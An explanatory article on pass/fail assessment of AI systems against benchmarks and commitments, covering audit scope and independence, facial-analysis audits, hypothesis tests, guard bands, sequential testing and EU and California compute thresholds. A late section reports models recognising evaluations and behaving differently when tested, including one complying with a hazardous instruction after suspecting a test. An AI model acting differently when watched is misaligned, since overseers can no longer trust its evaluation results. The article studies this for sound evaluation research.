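# True-False Assessment of AI Systems Against Benchmarks and Public Commitments

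## What a true-false assessment of an AI system is

A true-false assessment of an AI system checks one precise claim about a model or the organisation behind it. The verdict is true or false or, for a requirement, met or not met. The claim can concern a number, such as a model's score on a test, or conduct, such as a company's promise to publish safety results before it releases a model. The name comes from *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk by Miranda Bogen, who started the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit in Washington. Bogen discussed checking whether a model has exceeded some figure, or whether an organisation has kept a concrete rule or commitment, and described this as "basically a true-false type of statement". Bogen's more formal term is "specific assessment".

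Anyone who has the model and the test can check the claim "this model answers at least 90 percent of the questions on a certain mathematics test correctly" by running the model on the test and counting the correct answers. Nobody can check the claim "this model is safe" as it stands, because it doesn't specify which harm is meant, who is using the model, which safeguards are on, or how many failures would make the claim false. With those details added, the claim might read: "The version that the company put on sale on 1 March, with its normal safeguards on, gives usable instructions in answer to fewer than 1 percent of these 2,000 requests for help making a nerve agent, as judged by two chemists who grade separately."

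An assessor can find that claim true or false, but it is much narrower than the one it replaced. It doesn't cover cyberattacks or ways of asking that aren't among the 2,000 on the list. The share of bad answers on a fixed list is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something one cares about but cannot measure directly. How good a proxy it is depends on the test's validity, the degree to which it measures what its makers say it measures.

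### Four scopes of inquiry

People use "audit", "evaluation", "impact assessment" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points) for very different activities, and sometimes for the same one. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) sorts these activities by how narrow the assessor's question is and how independent the assessor is. It distinguishes four scopes by narrowness, with no sharp boundaries between them.

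An exploratory assessment has no fixed list of harms. Testers use a system however they like, or researchers interview the people it affects, and they record whatever they find. This reveals problems that nobody had thought to look for. In one of Bogen's examples, social scientists and developers studied a hospital's adoption of an AI system and learned how much depended on the nurses, who interpreted the system's recommendations and passed them on. A benchmark would probably have missed this. But there is no agreed standard for when an exploration has been thorough enough, and a company that explores its own product can avoid the parts likely to embarrass it.

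In a structured assessment, the assessor works through a list prepared in advance. The list might be the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, or the 21 categories given to participants in a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference. This method shows which known kinds of harm a developer has neglected, but it tends to miss harms that aren't on the list.

In a focused assessment, researchers study one harm using several methods. Someone looking into discrimination would measure disparities and also examine how human behaviour shaped the training data and what people do with the system's recommendations. This approach can explain how a harm arises and expose a bad metric, but it takes a good deal of time and staff.

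A specific assessment applies one defined benchmark, metric or requirement. Bogen traces the practice to field experiments on housing discrimination, in which researchers tested whether housing providers turned people away, or offered them different terms, because of a legally protected characteristic. A specific assessment can establish whether a problem that the assessor already suspects exists, and how large it is. The assessor needs broader kinds of inquiry to form that suspicion, which is why Bogen warns against settling on a metric too early.

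### Why the narrow kind is worth having

Broad inquiry finds more than a single number does, but a single number is still useful, mostly because people can base rules and decisions on it. A rule can require a developer to repair or withdraw any system that exceeds a limit. A regulator can keep a product off the market until it passes, and a customer can refuse to buy it. A measurement can also serve as evidence in court, as it already does in American employment cases. Lawyers compare the rates at which an employer selects people from different groups, and a ratio below 80 percent is a customary warning sign, though the litigation that follows generally needs further statistical tests.

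The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo a yearly audit, and the auditor must conclude with "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". These audits differ from a true-false assessment because the law lacks concrete expectations for how a platform should deal with particular risks. Bogen expects that it will be hard to get the right repairs from these audits.

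Bogen predicts that people will still argue about which metrics to use and whether someone has met them, and advises the field to prepare for these disputes.

### Three degrees of independence

Independence is the degree to which the assessor is free from the assessed party's control over scope, access and publication. Bogen's report divides it into low, medium (or "moderate") and high.

At low independence, a company examines itself. Before release, when the most can still be changed, its staff can inspect the model's internals, read internal documents and question the engineers. But they can also choose tests that the product is likely to pass. At medium independence, a reasonably disinterested party does the assessment, often under a contract with the company. At high independence, the assessors are journalists, academics and advocacy groups who may work without the company's knowledge,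 and some reviewers who act under a court or a regulator.

Assessments in the middle category can deserve quite different amounts of trust, even when they check much the same true-false question. HireVue and pymetrics both sold AI assessments of job applicants, and both had outsiders check whether their claims about bias were accurate. HireVue hired an auditing firm and required readers to accept a legal agreement before seeing the report. Readers could not tell how much the company had influenced the wording. The academics who examined pymetrics published their contract, protocol and budget. They were paid through a grant to their university before they delivered any results, and the contract barred the company from editing the findings except to protect proprietary information. Other scholars still objected to an apparent conflict of interest.

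Greater independence usually means less access to the system, so it does not always make an assessment better. An outsider may see only a system's public outputs, and a system can pass statistical tests for bias on its outputs while relying on stereotypes to produce them. Independence can also vary separately from scope. Bogen places New York City's law on automated hiring tools at high specificity and medium to high independence, whereas a company's open-ended red-teaming before a release is broad and has low independence.

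### The parts of an assessment

A specific assessment needs seven parts to reach a verdict and lead to action. The parts are the same whether the assessment concerns a number or conduct. The table lists them for the nerve-agent claim and for an invented rule about conduct.

| Part | A numerical limit | A rule about conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model gives usable nerve-agent instructions for fewer than 1 percent of the test requests | The company publishes its safety results by the day it releases a model |
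| Object | The version on sale on 1 March, with normal safeguards on | The company, for its release of 1 March |
| Quantity or condition | Share of the 2,000 requests that get a usable answer | Date on which the results became public |
| Procedure | Send each request once; two chemists grade the answers separately | Check the company's website and archived copies of it |
| Threshold | 1 percent | The day of release |
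| Decision rule | "Met" only if the whole margin of error lies below 1 percent | "Not met" if the results appear later, or leave out a test that the company had promised |
| Consequence | The company withdraws the model until it has fixed the fault | The regulator imposes a fine |

The rules about conduct in the right-hand column have thresholds, just as numerical limits do, though they can look softer because they involve almost no arithmetic. Their thresholds depend on what the words mean, so people may dispute whether a trial for a few hundred paying customers is a "release", or whether a two-page summary counts as "results". The remedy is the same as for a number, which is to settle the meaning before looking at the evidence.

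The object is the easiest part to get wrong. Companies change their models and the software around them all the time, so a verdict about "the model" that gives no version or date is close to useless a few months later. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when those stop holding.

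The threshold is the value or condition at which the verdict changes, while the decision rule turns a measurement and its uncertainty into a verdict. Suppose 18 of the 2,000 requests get a usable answer. That is 0.9 percent, under the limit, but another 2,000 similar requests might well produce 22, which would be over it. Somebody has to decide how to judge such a close result, preferably before the test. Bogen advises assessors to fix thresholds in advance, because otherwise they have too much room to explain away a bad result and the test is less likely to lead to action.

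An assessment can be done without a consequence attached, but then it may change nothing. In the talk, Bogen described seeing a number of audits and evaluations that identified a problem, but people found it interesting and carried on as before.

### Verification and evaluation

Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Their example is a figure for training compute, the amount of computation a developer used to train a model. They define evaluation more broadly, as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them. They use "assessment" for anything that involves verification, evaluation or both.

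Evaluation and verification can look identical in practice. A researcher who gives a new model a mathematics test to see how it does is evaluating it. If the developer has announced a score of 90 percent and the researcher runs the same test to check that claim, the work is verification. A true-false assessment is always ultimately verification, but it usually requires some evaluation to produce a score to compare with the claim. Checking a publication date requires hardly any.

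Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance that make explicit how much of a company's own account a verifier may take on trust. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information the company supplies. At the top level, the auditor has seen enough to rule out significant deception as well as honest error. In January 2026, they judged that the upper two levels were not yet feasible.

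### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Many of the claims worth checking come from safety frameworks, which are developers' published rules about which safeguards apply when a model reaches a given level of capability or risk. A level of capability that triggers safeguards under a framework is called a capability threshold. Under such a framework, a company might commit that once a model can give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon, it will protect the model's files against theft and block requests for such help before putting the model on sale.

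That sentence contains two true-false questions: whether the model has reached the threshold, and whether the company then did what it had promised. The promise is an ordinary rule about conduct. The threshold is harder to assess because "substantial help" isn't a quantity. Someone has to pick a proxy, such as a score on a biology test or a trial comparing novices with and without the model, and then decide how large a result counts as substantial. If the developer writes the threshold, picks the proxy, runs the test and announces the result, the assessment can be very specific and still have almost no independence.

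### Gender Shades

Bogen's main example of a narrow metric that led companies to act is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. The existing test sets that Buolamwini and Gebru examined contained mostly lighter-skinned people, so they built their own from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type.

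The products' overall accuracy looked respectable, at 87.9 to 93.7 percent, but error rates differed greatly between groups. They were at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men and ranged from 20.8 percent (Microsoft) to 34.7 percent (IBM) for darker-skinned women. To check whether worse photographs from the African parliaments explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the South African pictures, whose resolution was comparable to that of the European ones, and found the same pattern.

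Bogen lists Buolamwini and Gebru's study among specific assessments because it applied one defined metric, though it did not give a true-false verdict. Buolamwini and Gebru set no passing error rate and had no penalty to impose, but they reported simple error rates for named companies. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit. It also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not included.

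| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | The same, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | no test | 31.4% |
| Kairos | no test | 22.5% |

Public naming probably worked. But nobody had run this test on the Amazon and Kairos products in 2017, so they may have been improving too.

IBM's figure also shows how much a result can depend on the test procedure. The company ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women, where Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97 percent. IBM counted only classifications with a confidence score above 99 percent, while Raji and Buolamwini counted every face that the software classified. If the maximum error rate for a pass had been 5 percent, for example, IBM would have passed under its own procedure and failed under theirs.

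A later test suggests that the improvement was mostly limited to what the audits had measured. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) ran Microsoft's and Amazon's software on pictures of 80 celebrities in October 2019, after Amazon had also released a new version. On gender, the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups had fallen to 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon. Clarifai, which the earlier audits had not covered, had a gap of 19.10 points. But in estimating age to within eight years, Microsoft's gap was 29.47 points and Amazon's 29.10, and accuracy was again lowest for darker-skinned women. Raji and colleagues cautiously suggest that companies may fix only the tasks on which auditors publicly test them. They had no earlier figures for age, so that gap may once have been wider. They warn lawmakers against treating such audits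 as certificates that the technology is safe.

They also question the task itself, because software that sorts faces into male and female leaves out non-binary people and can harm transgender people. Narrowing the error gap fixes neither problem. According to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, a retrospective from Buolamwini's advocacy group, IBM no longer produces facial recognition or analysis software, and Microsoft announced that it would retire face-based gender classification in 2023.

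## How a test result becomes a pass or a fail

In the nerve-agent example, the model gave 18 usable answers to 2,000 requests, just under the limit of 1 percent. But a model whose true rate was exactly 1 percent would give 18 or fewer about 38 percent of the time, so the result is weak evidence that this model's true rate is under the limit.

Auditors usually use a hypothesis test to turn a test result into a pass or a fail. They decide beforehand how unlikely a result must be to count as proof.

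### The audit as a hypothesis test

The true rate, p, is how often the model shows the tested behavior across all the cases the claim covers. The limit on p is p0. Nobody can observe p directly, so the auditor runs n trials and counts the successes, k. A "success" means only that the model showed the behavior, even when that behavior is dangerous.

The auditor also needs a null hypothesis, the assumption that stands until the evidence overturns it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares it to a presumption in law. If the auditor presumes that the company complies (p is at or below p0), the burden of proof falls on the auditor or regulator, who has to show that the rate is too high. If the auditor presumes that the company does not comply (p is at or above p0), the company has to show that the rate is low enough.

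The auditor then assumes that the null hypothesis is true and calculates how often chance alone would produce evidence against it at least as strong as the observed result. If the answer is 5 percent or less, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis. Otherwise, the auditor does not reject it. This 5 percent threshold is the significance level, and it is only a convention.

A test can pass a model that breaks the limit (a false pass) or fail one that keeps it (a false fail). The significance level caps only the probability of wrongly overturning the presumption, which is a false pass if the auditor presumes non-compliance and a false fail if the auditor presumes compliance. The opposite error can be very common when n is small. The test's power is the probability of avoiding that error by overturning the presumption when it is wrong.

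A small test can easily miss a large violation. Suppose the limit is 10 percent, the auditor presumes compliance, and the test has five trials. To reject compliance at the 5 percent level, the auditor needs at least three successes. A model with a true rate of 20 percent, twice the limit, would still pass about 94 percent of the time. "We found no statistically significant evidence of a violation" therefore means very little unless the reader knows the test's power.

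Cen and Alur raise a related problem with New York City's law on hiring tools, which they say calls for a "statistically significant" audit without naming the null hypothesis. A significance test can reject a null hypothesis but cannot confirm it, so an auditor who presumes compliance could collect data on a compliant company forever without reaching a significant result. They also point out that the burden of proof affects how much companies want to disclose. A company presumed compliant does best by handing over as little data as it can, while one presumed noncompliant has a reason to share more.

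### How many trials a clean result needs

For a dangerous capability, the cautious choice is to presume that the model has it. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, presented at ICML 2026) starts from this presumption and examines when k successes in n trials justify the conclusion that the success probability p is below a threshold p0.

The easiest case is a clean result, meaning no successes. If the true rate were exactly p0, the model would avoid a success on any one trial with probability 1 - p0, and on all n independent trials with probability (1 - p0)^n. A higher true rate would make a clean result even less likely, so the auditor only needs to check p0. For the model to pass, (1 - p0)^n must be at most 0.05, which requires at least 59 trials for a limit of 5 percent and 299 for a limit of 1 percent.

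A single success makes the test longer. The auditor now has to add up the chances of seeing no successes and of seeing exactly one:

(1 - p0)^n + n × p0 × (1 - p0)^(n-1) ≤ 0.05

With a 5 percent limit, this takes 93 trials.

Longer tests also have more power. A model with a true rate of 1 percent, one-fifth of a 5 percent limit, has no successes in 59 trials only about 55 percent of the time. If the auditor plans from the start to run 93 trials and allow one success, the same model passes about 76 percent of the time, and the chance of a false pass is still no more than 5 percent.

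Stricter limits on the failure rate require many more trials. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), Kaur calculates that it takes 2,995 trials without a failure to support a limit of 0.1 percent, and almost 300,000 to support a limit of 0.001 percent. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent would get through all 520 without a failure 59 percent of the time.

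Kaur does not conclude that such tests are useless. To test for a rate of 1 percent, 520 independent prompts are more than enough, and a result that can't establish a given limit still supports some upper bound on the rate. As a rule of thumb, a clean result on n trials puts the rate below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. For 520 prompts, that is a little under 0.6 percent. That bound is too high to support a developer's assurance of "no harmful outputs observed" when the harm would be catastrophic at one in 10,000.

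Current practice seems to fall well short of this standard. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations had too little statistical power for the limits implied by the accompanying policy claims. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both harmful results and trials.

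The 5 percent level is also open to question, because it treats a false pass on nerve agents much like a false pass on spelling. Kaur instead derives the standard of evidence from how bad each error would be. Suppose that a regulator regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay, and initially considers it equally likely that the model's harm rate is 1 percent or half that. A clean result then justifies release only if it is at least 100 times likelier at the lower rate than at the higher one, which takes 915 prompts. If both rates are ten times smaller, it takes 9,204. The prior odds and the ratio of harms are debatable, but Kaur's method states them explicitly, while the 5 percent convention leaves a similar judgement unstated.

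### Six wrong answers in a hundred

Results near the limit are harder to judge. Suppose a company may sell a customer-service model only if the model gets fewer than 10 percent of questions wrong, and it gets 6 wrong in a test of 100.

The observed rate is well below the 10 percent limit, but a model with a true error rate of exactly 10 percent would get 6 or fewer answers wrong about 12 percent of the time. That is above the 5 percent threshold, so the company fails if it has to prove that it complies. It passes if the auditor has to prove a violation, because 6 wrong answers are no evidence of a rate above 10 percent.

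The table shows the verdicts for each possible count at the 5 percent level. In the last column, the auditor requires proof for either verdict.

| Wrong answers in 100 | Company must prove compliance | Auditor must prove a violation | Proof needed either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Met | Met | Met |
| 5 to 15 | Not met | Met | Undecided |
| 16 or more | Not met | Not met | Not met |

The middle row covers a wide range of results, and whether a company passes there depends on who bears the burden of proof. A dispute between the online lender Upstart and the outside monitor of its lending model was partly about how to treat this kind of uncertainty.

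"Undecided" is the right answer when the evidence can't overturn either presumption and the decision can wait for more. "Not met" would be less honest, because many readers would think the auditor had found a violation. A larger test could settle the matter. If the model gave 12 wrong answers in a planned test of 200 questions, its error rate would still be 6 percent, but a model at the limit would do that well only about 3 percent of the time, so the company would have its proof.

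Sometimes the decision can't wait. If a product launches next week, for example, the regulator has to allow it or block it, and a result of "undecided" will lead to one or the other by default. The law or contract should set that default in advance, based on whether wrongly allowing the product or wrongly blocking it would do more damage.

However, requiring proof of compliance can keep a compliant model from passing. A model with a true error rate of 6 percent should pass, but it gets 4 or fewer answers wrong in only 28 percent of 100-question tests. In the other 72 percent, the company fails or has to pay for more testing.

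### Guard bands

People who check grocery scales and voltmeters also have to decide between a pass and a fail when measurements are uncertain. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), is a guide to deciding whether a product meets a specification in such cases. OIML reproduced it from a joint committee of measurement bodies, which calls it JCGM 106.

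The guide distinguishes a tolerance limit, which applies to the true value, from an acceptance limit, which applies to the measured one. If the two are equal, the decision rule is called "simple acceptance", and whatever measures below the limit passes. Under this rule, the probability of a wrong verdict can reach 50 percent when the measurement falls right at the limit. In the customer-service example, a model with a true error rate of 11 percent would get 10 or fewer wrong in about 45 percent of tests. Anthropic faced a close case in 2026, when the estimated speed-up was about two and the threshold for AI-accelerated research was a factor of two.

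A tester can reduce false passes by setting the acceptance limit inside the tolerance limit. The gap between the two limits is called the guard band. Testers often make it twice the standard uncertainty of the measurement. If the measurement errors follow a normal distribution, an accepted item then has at most a 2.3 percent chance of violating the specification.

The hypothesis test for the nerve-agent claim creates a guard band too. With 2,000 requests, a tolerance limit of 1 percent and the burden of proof on the company, the model passes only if it gives 12 usable answers or fewer, so the acceptance limit is 0.6 percent. The 18 answers in the original example, or 0.9 percent, fall between the two limits.

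A guard band can also lie on the other side of the limit, to protect people from false accusations. OIML gives the example of a police radar whose standard uncertainty is 2 percent of the measured speed. If the speed limit is 100 kilometres an hour and the police want to be 99.9 percent sure that a driver was speeding before they issue a ticket, they should issue one only when the radar reads 107 or above.

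Either kind of guard band reduces one type of error but increases the other, and only a more precise measurement reduces both. According to the guide, the choice of limits is a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences, and errors are rarer when a factory seldom makes anything close to the limit. This is a worry for AI because a developer that keeps adjusting a model until it just passes will produce many models close to the limit.

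### Peeking, retesting and moving the limit

The 5 percent guarantee depends on the auditor fixing the number of trials before starting. Suppose the limit is 5 percent and an auditor plans 59 trials, sees one success, and then runs another 34, intending to pass the model if there are no more successes. Passing a model with no successes in 59 trials, or with at most one in 93, is a valid test if planned on its own. Using the second test as a fallback for the first gives a model at the limit two chances to pass, which raises its probability of a false pass from 5 percent to about 7.5 percent.

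The chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis keeps rising as an auditor checks the data more often. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an auditor who recalculates after every trial and stops as soon as the result is significant is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

Retesting causes a similar problem. If a company submits ten slightly different versions of a model, each with a true rate exactly at the limit, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will pass a test with a 5 percent error rate. The chance is the same when one model is tested for ten separate dangerous capabilities. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among the tests, so each of the ten is allowed an error rate of only 0.5 percent. Showing that a model is below a limit of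 1 percent then takes 528 clean trials for each capability instead of 299. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi work out this correction and a related one, the Simes correction, for capability tests. Both require knowing the number of tests in advance. Cen and Alur describe this as an unsolved problem for repeated audits, and add that reusing data from one audit to the next also invalidates the guarantees.

With 6 wrong answers in 100, the company can't show that its rate of wrong answers is below 10 percent, but it can show that the rate is below 12. If the company sets its limit at 12 percent only after seeing this result, the claim is still statistically sound, but a "pass" is meaningless because the company could have found a limit to suit almost any result. Trying several scoring methods and reporting the most flattering one is worse, since it also raises the test's error rate. Kaur recommends that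 developers publicly register the harm categories, the sampling plan and the decision criteria before deciding whether to release a model.

### Tests that allow peeking

Expert graders are expensive, so auditors have good reason to check results as they come in. If the first 50 answers are enough to decide between a pass and a fail, auditors don't need to pay for grading all 2,000. Sequential tests allow this by accounting for the repeated checks in the calculation.

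The oldest well-known version is the sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s. After each trial, the auditor compares how probable the results so far would be under two specific rates, one acceptable and one not. The test ends when the ratio of these two probabilities goes above an upper bound or below a lower one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that a test of this type gives the same guarantees with up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

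More recent "anytime-valid" methods remain valid no matter how often the auditor checks the results or why the auditor stops testing. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of reforms in statistics, explains them by describing a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the null hypothesis is true. Large winnings are unlikely in a fair game, so they are evidence that the null hypothesis is false.

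In the customer-service example, the null hypothesis is that the model's true error rate is at least 10 percent. The bettor starts with $1 and bets that the rate is 5 percent. Every correct answer multiplies the money by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056, and every wrong answer multiplies it by 0.05/0.10, which halves it. If the true rate is 10 percent, these gains and losses cancel on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the money ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20. So the auditor can check after every answer and declare a pass as soon as the money reaches $20, with at most a 5 percent chance of a false pass.

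A pass takes 56 questions if every answer is correct. An ordinary test with a number of trials fixed in advance would need only 29, but it would not let the auditor stop at any time. (A bettor who staked everything on a rate of zero would also need only 29, but would lose everything at the first wrong answer.) After 6 wrong answers in 100, the bettor has about $2.50. The result is again undecided, but the auditor may now continue, and 39 more correct answers in a row would be enough for a pass.

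The same idea can detect whether a model has changed since someone approved it. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2025) compared language models with altered versions that no longer had their safety training. A scoring program rated how toxic the answers were, and the auditor could stop at any point. The test needed hundreds of prompts. It detected the change in almost 80 percent of cases, even for the altered versions closest to the original Llama 3 model, and raised false alarms less than 5 percent of the time. Users can set a tolerance so that trivial changes don't set off the alarm.

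Alternatively, a Bayesian auditor starts with a prior belief about the rate and updates it after each trial. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses this approach for language models, on the principle that the conclusion depends only on the prior and the data, not on why the auditor stopped. The approach still assumes that the questions come in random order and that the model stays the same during the test. According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Bayes factors, a common Bayesian measure of evidence, are immune to early stopping only under specific conditions on the prior and the hypotheses.

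### Audits that hunt for weak spots

All of these tests concern an average rate over some set of cases. Many auditors instead try a few cases, notice that the model struggles with one kind, such as questions about housing, and then try more of that kind. This is a sensible way to find faults, but the resulting sample is useless for estimating an average because the auditor deliberately looked for failures.

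Zhou and colleagues set a minimum score and search for a "failure mode", a group of cases that makes up at least a certain share of the total and on which the model's average score is below the minimum. They test two null hypotheses at the same time. The "model's null" is that no failure mode exists, and rejecting it means that the model fails. The "auditor's null" is that the auditor's search will find a failure mode within a set budget of trials, and rejecting it means that the model passes this particular audit. If they can reject neither, the audit is inconclusive.

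Both tests use the betting method. The auditor can fail a model at any time but can pass it only when the budget runs out, because an auditor who has found nothing after 30 trials might still find something on the 40th. The researchers prove that no valid method can do meaningfully better.

One test of the method used an AI system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as unstable housing or drug use, from clinical notes. Human annotators had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the humans 88 percent of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58 to 100 percent across categories. The required minimum was 83 percent, so the system would pass on its overall average. The automated auditor was not given the categories, but it learned from the text alone to concentrate on those with low accuracy. In an example run, it found that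 the system failed.

In simulations with difficult science questions, an auditor who already knew where the fault lay could prove it in 15 to 25 observations. Auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan did much worse and often passed faulty models. Zhou and colleagues note that these passes are mathematically correct, since the models did pass those audits, but that people could easily misread them as proof of robustness. A pass supports a claim of robustness only if the auditor's strategy would find any failure mode that exists, and then only as the budget becomes very large. The paper offers no way to measure how good an auditor is, so readers can't tell whether a given pass meets the first condition.

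### What more trials cannot fix

A large sample reduces random error but doesn't fix several other problems that can make a test misleading. It can make those problems worse by making the result look more precise than it is.

The formulas assume independent trials, but the prompts in a benchmark are often variations on a few templates. A model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (m - 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as roughly 153 independent ones, too few to support a limit of 1 percent. Running every prompt 100 times would not help much, because the number of templates would stay the same.

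Sampling several answers to each prompt can also make it unclear what the reported rate measures. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 test prompts and reported that its Claude 2 model gave a harmful answer to 4 of the prompts. Kaur points out that this doesn't show how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, which is the figure that matters to users.

A clean result bounds the rate only for the kinds of cases the auditor sampled, which may not resemble real ones. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This is limited evidence against the benchmarks, because they imitate attackers and the queries came from ordinary users. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. For the worst harms, a realistic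 test may not be possible. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of bioweapons: testers can't watch an amateur try to build one with a model's help, so they may have to use multiple-choice questions about making a pathogen.

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) distinguish claims about a model's average performance from claims that it always follows a rule, such as "it adds any two numbers correctly". An auditor can estimate an average from a random sample without knowing how the model works. But a model that passes every test could still break the rule on a small set of cases the auditor didn't try. Wu and colleagues prove that for broad classes of models, no feasible number of questions can rule this out unless the auditor knows something about the model's structure.

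Weak elicitation, meaning that the testers didn't bring out the model's full abilities, is probably a bigger problem in tests of dangerous capabilities. A model may fail a hacking task because it can't hack, or because the testers gave it poor instructions and no tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success establishes a lower bound on what a model can do, but users may later get much more out of it. *Safety Cases* (2024), which examines how developers could justify that a system is safe, therefore recommends a large safety margin before anyone argues that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. The margin works like a guard band, but it has to allow for future tools and techniques as well as sampling error.

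One partial remedy is a positive control, in which testers try their method on a model they know has the capability and measure how often they bring it out. In Kaur's example, a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. A failure against a new model is then nine times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe, which is as much evidence as a fixed benchmark might provide with thousands of prompts. If the campaign succeeds against 90 percent of both, its failure provides no evidence. Kaur adds that a whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, and that almost no laboratory publishes the results of its positive controls.

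A positive control relies on the new model behaving in the test as it would elsewhere. Models can often recognise a test, and they sometimes mention it in their written reasoning. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.7 did so in about 9 percent of transcripts in one evaluation. The resulting error can go in either direction. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or behave badly because it has worked out that a simulation has no real consequences.

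How much this matters in practice is still unclear. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of hazardous tasks in chat and in simulated robot control, the DeepSeek V4.1 Flash model acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes where it suspected a test and in 39 percent of the other episodes. This is only a correlation, and in one episode the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct behaviour in a test, then carried out the instruction anyway. Experiments that directly alter a model's reasoning have also had mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which it had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight models. It also cites evidence that models may act more safely because of what they learned about evaluations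 in training, without mentioning a test, so counting such mentions may miss part of the problem.

Researchers with access to a model's internals, which most outside auditors lack, can also adjust the model's internal activity during a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then used this method to make it behave as it did with real users. The paper also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. The result was in effect "undecided", and running the same test for longer would not have changed it.

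## Training compute thresholds in EU and California law

An assessor can determine how much computation was used to train a model without running it, so weak elicitation and models that recognise tests don't affect the result. Two laws attach duties to this number. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold at 10^26.

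Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do, which does not determine whether it will cause harm. Both laws use thresholds to select models for closer scrutiny. Neither law bans a model for being large or classifies it as safe or dangerous based on the threshold.

### Counting the operations

A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. During training, a language model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) in its training data. A prediction takes about two operations for each parameter, the adjustable numbers inside the model: one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Total training compute, C, is therefore roughly

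C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold and 36 percent of California's.

The formula appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which aren't binding but set out how the Commission will enforce the law. The guidelines offer it for some large "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. Other models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the example model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token, its training compute would be about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, below both thresholds.

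The guidelines also accept a count based on hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is each chip's top speed in operations per second, and U is the average share of that speed the chips achieved. The guidelines put the top speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 989 trillion operations per second and assume 50 percent utilisation in their examples. At that speed and utilisation, 10,000 H100s would take 84 days to perform 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

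### What each line triggers

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such capabilities make it a general-purpose model "with systemic risk". Its provider, the company that puts it on the EU market, must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against cyberattack.

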